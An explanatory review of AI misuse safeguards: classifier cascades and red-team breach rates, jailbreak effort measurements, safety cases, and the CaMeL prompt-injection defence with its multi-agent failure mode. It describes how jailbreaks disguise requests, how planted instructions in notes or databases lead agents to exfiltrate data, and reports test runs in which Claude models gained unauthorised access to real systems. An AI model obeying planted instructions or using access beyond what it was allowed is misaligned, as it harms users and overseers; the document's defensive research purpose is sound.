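Anthropic's classifiers are among the best-documented layers in commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which puts one classifier before the model and another after it. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and use a language model to generate training examples from it. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and the input classifier can also catch instructions meant to get around the output classifier. People spent thousands of hours trying to break this system. Cunningham and colleagues report that it added 23% to computing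 costs and refused 0.38% of real queries.

Further testing of this design exposed two kinds of weakness. Some attacks split a harmful request across a longer harmless text, and some made the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without seeing the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable, so the attacker gets worse answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce the model's capability less.

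Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer together with the question. To save computation, they then added a first classifier that needs less computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe that sends about 5.5% of real traffic to the second, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

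Paid red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk breach if it obtained answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Real queries refused | Computing cost relative to the two-classifier system |
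|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap and expensive classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The top row describes the team's own version of the 2025 design, with stricter limits on refusals. Four of its 13 breaches worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one breach, which took 30 hours. None of them found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

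The savings in computation are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the queries were independent, one breach in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the two separate classifiers. The queries are not independent, because a red-teamer may send hundreds while developing a single attack. For the system with a low-compute and a high-compute text classifier, the paid programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

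In a cascade of this kind, an attack that the lightweight first classifier classifies as harmless never reaches the more compute-intensive second one, so miss rates do not multiply as they would across three independent barriers. If both stages had to flag an attack to block it, and each missed 5% of attacks, the cascade would miss between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if the failures were independent. It would raise fewer false alarms than either stage alone, since both would have to flag the same harmless input. Developers therefore set the first stage to send anything remotely suspicious to the second. The number of layers is a poor measure of security unless one knows which of them can block an attack alone.

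OpenAI uses a similar mixture of refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the attacks, so these percentages do not bound the success rate of new ones.

### The effort needed to break safeguards

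The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's researchers had found one in every system they had tested. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same task took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

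That comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found other areas much easier to attack, and some recent systems still fell to widely known methods. In data from a public contest, model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute attributes the 40-fold gain to targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models.

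Later tests gave similar results. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the researchers from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 in reporting that the researchers again found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours.

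Attack costs also vary between developers, and an attacker who needs only one capable model will choose the cheapest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did badly in the FAR.AI tests described earlier, for less than $300 each.

### Defence in depth as a cost argument

Since experts keep finding breaches, the case for layered safeguards depends on how much effort a breach takes and how long it keeps working. A person who wants to misuse a model may lack the skill or patience for a search that takes an expert seven hours. Those who persist have to send many suspicious prompts, which gives the provider a chance to notice them.

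Detection can greatly reduce the advantage of repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, and needs eleven accounts on average for one success. Without account closures, a thousand attempts from one account would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the monitored system. An attack developed on another model may work on the first attempt, with no earlier failures to detect.

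The developer can also look for breaches before attackers do and repair them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It also says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. OpenAI says its collaboration with the Institute on safeguards against biological misuse continues after a model is launched.

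How quickly a developer responds matters because finding an attack takes much more effort than reusing it. If a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and a thousand people use it before the developer notices, the search took less than two minutes per user. If the developer blocks it within a day, the next group has to start another search, though a shorter one if close variants of the attack still work.

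Delay has some value even if attackers eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. In that time, defenders can put the same capability to good use and prepare for attacks. The buffer helps with software flaws, which people can repair once a model has found them. It helps less when a single answer does lasting harm, because closing an account does not take back what its owner has learned. The buffer also shrinks when another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, or with public weights that let anyone remove the safeguards.

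Some breaches are more serious than others. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how many kinds of request they cover and how easy they are to use. Such grades suit a cost argument better than a count of breaches does.

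Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems with permission, because the prompts look like a criminal's. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking such work until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be trustworthy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, the company released the same model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and only the more restricted one, Claude Fable 5.1, is for general use.

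### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older safety engineering, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard. The paper distinguishes cases based on inability, where the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help, from cases based on safeguards, which a developer needs once the model has the dangerous capability.

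*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical model. Its main claim is that releasing the model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. It breaks this claim into smaller ones that people can test. The argument includes the developer's reaction time, which is the time needed to notice rising risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The paper uses one month, which it calls an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's own cautious estimate.

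The available evidence can support a claim of this form. Red-teaming gives an estimate of the hours and skill that a breach requires. Risk can then be estimated by combining this with assumptions about how many people would invest that effort, how much a breach would help them and how soon the developer would respond. The assumptions about attackers are the weakest part, because nobody can draw a random sample of future terrorists and measure how long they persist. A careful case would therefore show how the conclusion changes if there are ten times as many attackers, or if they find a breach in a tenth of the time.

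Measured failure rates cannot show that no jailbreak exists, and a developer is not justified in multiplying the layers' separate miss rates without evidence that the layers fail independently under the relevant attacks. A bound of 3/n from a fixed set of attacks does not apply to new attacks that people design. A red-team result for one configuration does not establish that the next is safe, which is why there was a gap in the evidence for GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards were not verified. An estimate of seven hours per breach would need to be tested again after an automated attack was announced, even if the developer had changed nothing.

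## Guarantees that hold whatever the prompt says

The argument from composition applies to guarantees about how a model responds to a set of inputs. A developer can avoid it by proving limits on what the surrounding system can do. A language model produces only text, and ordinary software has to turn that text into an action such as sending an email or moving money. If the software has no way to send email, no prompt can make the system send one, however many transformations the attacker composed.

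A useful assistant needs some of these powers, so its design has to control when it may use them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that does this to defend against prompt injection (instructions planted in emails, files or web pages).

### From a request to a program

Most assistants put the user's request and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, blames prompt injection on this mixing, since no known method makes a model reliably obey one part of a text and ignore instructions in another. Willison proposed dividing the work between two models in 2023, and CaMeL builds on that idea.

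The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Using a restricted version of Python, it writes a program that fixes which tools to use, in what order and under what conditions. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. It can only return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results in variables. The privileged model never receives the contents of these variables.

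In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model writes a program with five steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name from the notes.
3. Have it extract Bob's email address.
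4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every file to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow this line, but it can only return a name and an address. The program has no step that forwards other files, so the system does not forward them.

The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address in step 3. If this succeeds, step 5 would send Bob's document to the attacker, and dividing the work between two models does not prevent this.

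### Permissions that travel with the data

CaMeL therefore gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is also untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that people have written for that tool. The policy checks the call's arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. A policy for email might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

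This policy stops step 5 whether the address is the attacker's or Bob's, because either one would have come from the same notes. The system can go ahead if Bob is already a trusted contact, and otherwise it has to ask the user. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who are asked too often may start approving everything.

### The property and its proof

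Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central property, control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request, d the untrusted data, and π the program that the privileged model writes for u. The property is:

For every d, the sequence of tool calls that the system makes is a path through π.

With policies switched on, each of these calls must also satisfy its policy. Since d can be any string, the statement covers everything that h4rm3l or any other attack language can produce, and it holds even if neither model is robust.

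The privileged model writes π without receiving d, and the interpreter makes only the calls that π contains. The data can still affect which branch of the program runs. If π pays an invoice when it is overdue and files it otherwise, a forged date can trigger the payment, but it cannot add a step that changes the account's password.

Such a program is also much easier to verify than a neural network. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's programs for a standard benchmark averaged 52 lines and five tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts each program into a finite set of states and checks every path before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids sending money to a recipient whose details come from untrusted text. The check assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe program but should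 not overlook a path that breaks a rule. *CaMeLoT* could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

### Benchmark results and lost tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used for CaMeL, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, and 35 goals an attacker may pursue through planted text. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests with other models and settings gave lower rates when the policies were on. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a test of an adapted version of CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without policies.

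| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |

Of the 48 tasks lost in the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 failed because the program did not do what the user wanted. The policies blocked most of the other 26, although no task contained an attack. Many ordinary requests, such as paying a bill that arrived by email, need untrusted data to reach a sensitive tool.

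In Garby and colleagues' results, the policies stopped one attack and reduced the number of completed tasks by 14. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the program would not normally contain, so the division between the two models is usually enough to stop it. The one attack that succeeded without policies was an exception among these 97. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents determined the tool calls. Policies matter more in the other 47 combinations, where the program may already contain the calls that the attack needs, and a fixed set of attacks probably understates the policies' value.

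These attack counts are also weak evidence for the guarantee itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, with no added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. The reason to expect CaMeL to withstand such attacks is the argument about its design.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when one agent delegates work to others, as in many current systems, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the applicants' data from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarise the data, and passes the summary to a notification agent. The attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the data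 to an outside email address.

The first two agents follow their programs correctly, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats the whole instruction as a trusted user request. That agent's privileged model therefore reads the planted line and writes a program that also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this is a general problem, assuming that for any two tools available to an agent, some request makes the agent pass one tool's result to the other. Under this assumption, if a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request leads one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The second agent's program then depends on that data, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity.

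Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, gives each call between agents two separate channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separate use of CaMeL exploited the gap between agents, and an attacker who knows about that gap could target it every time.

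The team measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. On average, the completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower for separate CaMeL agents than for unprotected ones, and a further 3.2 points lower for multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data. An unprotected agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its program already provides for it.

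### Harmful answers and false content

CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. If a user asks for instructions for a weapon, a program that gets them from a model and displays them still preserves control-flow integrity. Blocking the program from displaying text would prevent this, but a chatbot has to display text. The guarantee is therefore useful against harms that require an action, such as making a payment or leaking a file, but not when the text itself is the harm.

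Text shown to an honest user can also carry an attack. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect the assistant's final reply to the user. A summary may repeat a planted request to forward a file, and the user may then forward the file.

Permitted actions can have the wrong content too. In the example with Bob, the attacker could change the document's name in the notes. If Bob is allowed to read the substituted file, the policy allows the file to be sent and Bob receives the wrong document.

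Garby and colleagues' agent stopped all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had explicitly marked those contents as trusted, because otherwise it could not have carried out the request. Labels record where text came from, so a real bill and a forged one in the same file would get the same label.

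Branches give attackers more openings when an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting, where programs averaged 40 branches instead of four. One routine step was to dismiss a website's cookie notice. When the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The click was part of the program, and a policy can't easily judge a click from its screen coordinates. The protected agent was also much less useful. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the protected version completed 28% in one attempt and 57% when allowed five.

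### Errors in policies and software

A policy that does not restrict a dangerous tool allows its misuse on every prompt. Even a correct policy depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found several errors in how CaMeL's interpreter assigns them. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer string could make the value count as trusted.

Another error occurs when code does not run. Suppose a program sets two variables, A and B, to "true". If a secret bank balance is above some threshold, the program changes A to "false". Then, if A is "true", it changes B to "false". B is "true" at the end exactly when the balance is high, so it reveals information about the balance. But when the balance is high, the line that changes B never runs, so the interpreter never labels B as secret. An attacker cannot write this program, so the leak occurs only if the privileged model writes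 similar code. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and has the same error.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and verified a theorem about it with the proof checker Lean. Suppose two runs differ only in their secret inputs, and fail to finish with probabilities a and b. The theorem implies that the distributions of their public outputs differ by at most (a + b)/2 in statistical distance. If both runs always finish, their public outputs have the same distribution. A similar result protects trusted outputs from untrusted inputs, unless the program explicitly marks untrusted data as trusted.

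The theorem covers the interpreter the team runs and any code a model writes for it. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Someone must still label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The proof also treats the outside world as part of the program.

### A test environment with an open connection

A mistake outside the software can also defeat a limit on actions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to attack the systems of fictional companies. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fault was in a third party's test environment, and the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

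The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the connection. Anthropic reports that the models ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Preventing harm therefore depended largely on isolation.

A proof that nothing can leave an isolated network would not have helped here, because the machines were not on one. The prompt described a restriction that nobody had enforced. However, an assumption such as network isolation is much easier to test than a model's behaviour on all prompts. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from the machine before the model starts, and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

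### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing dangerous material from its training data. A model that has not learned how to make a weapon cannot explain how, however an attacker disguises the request. But nobody has a proof that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, since it may infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

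*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data. The baseline model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The study concludes that filtering makes a model's safeguards harder to undo by tampering, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The most resistant model in the study combined the strictest filter with two further kinds of safety training. These results still measure resistance only to the tampering that the researchers tried.

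Removing knowledge probably works better for specialised facts that a model cannot easily infer than for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that developers want their models to have. Even after specialised facts are removed, a user or a search tool can supply them in the prompt.
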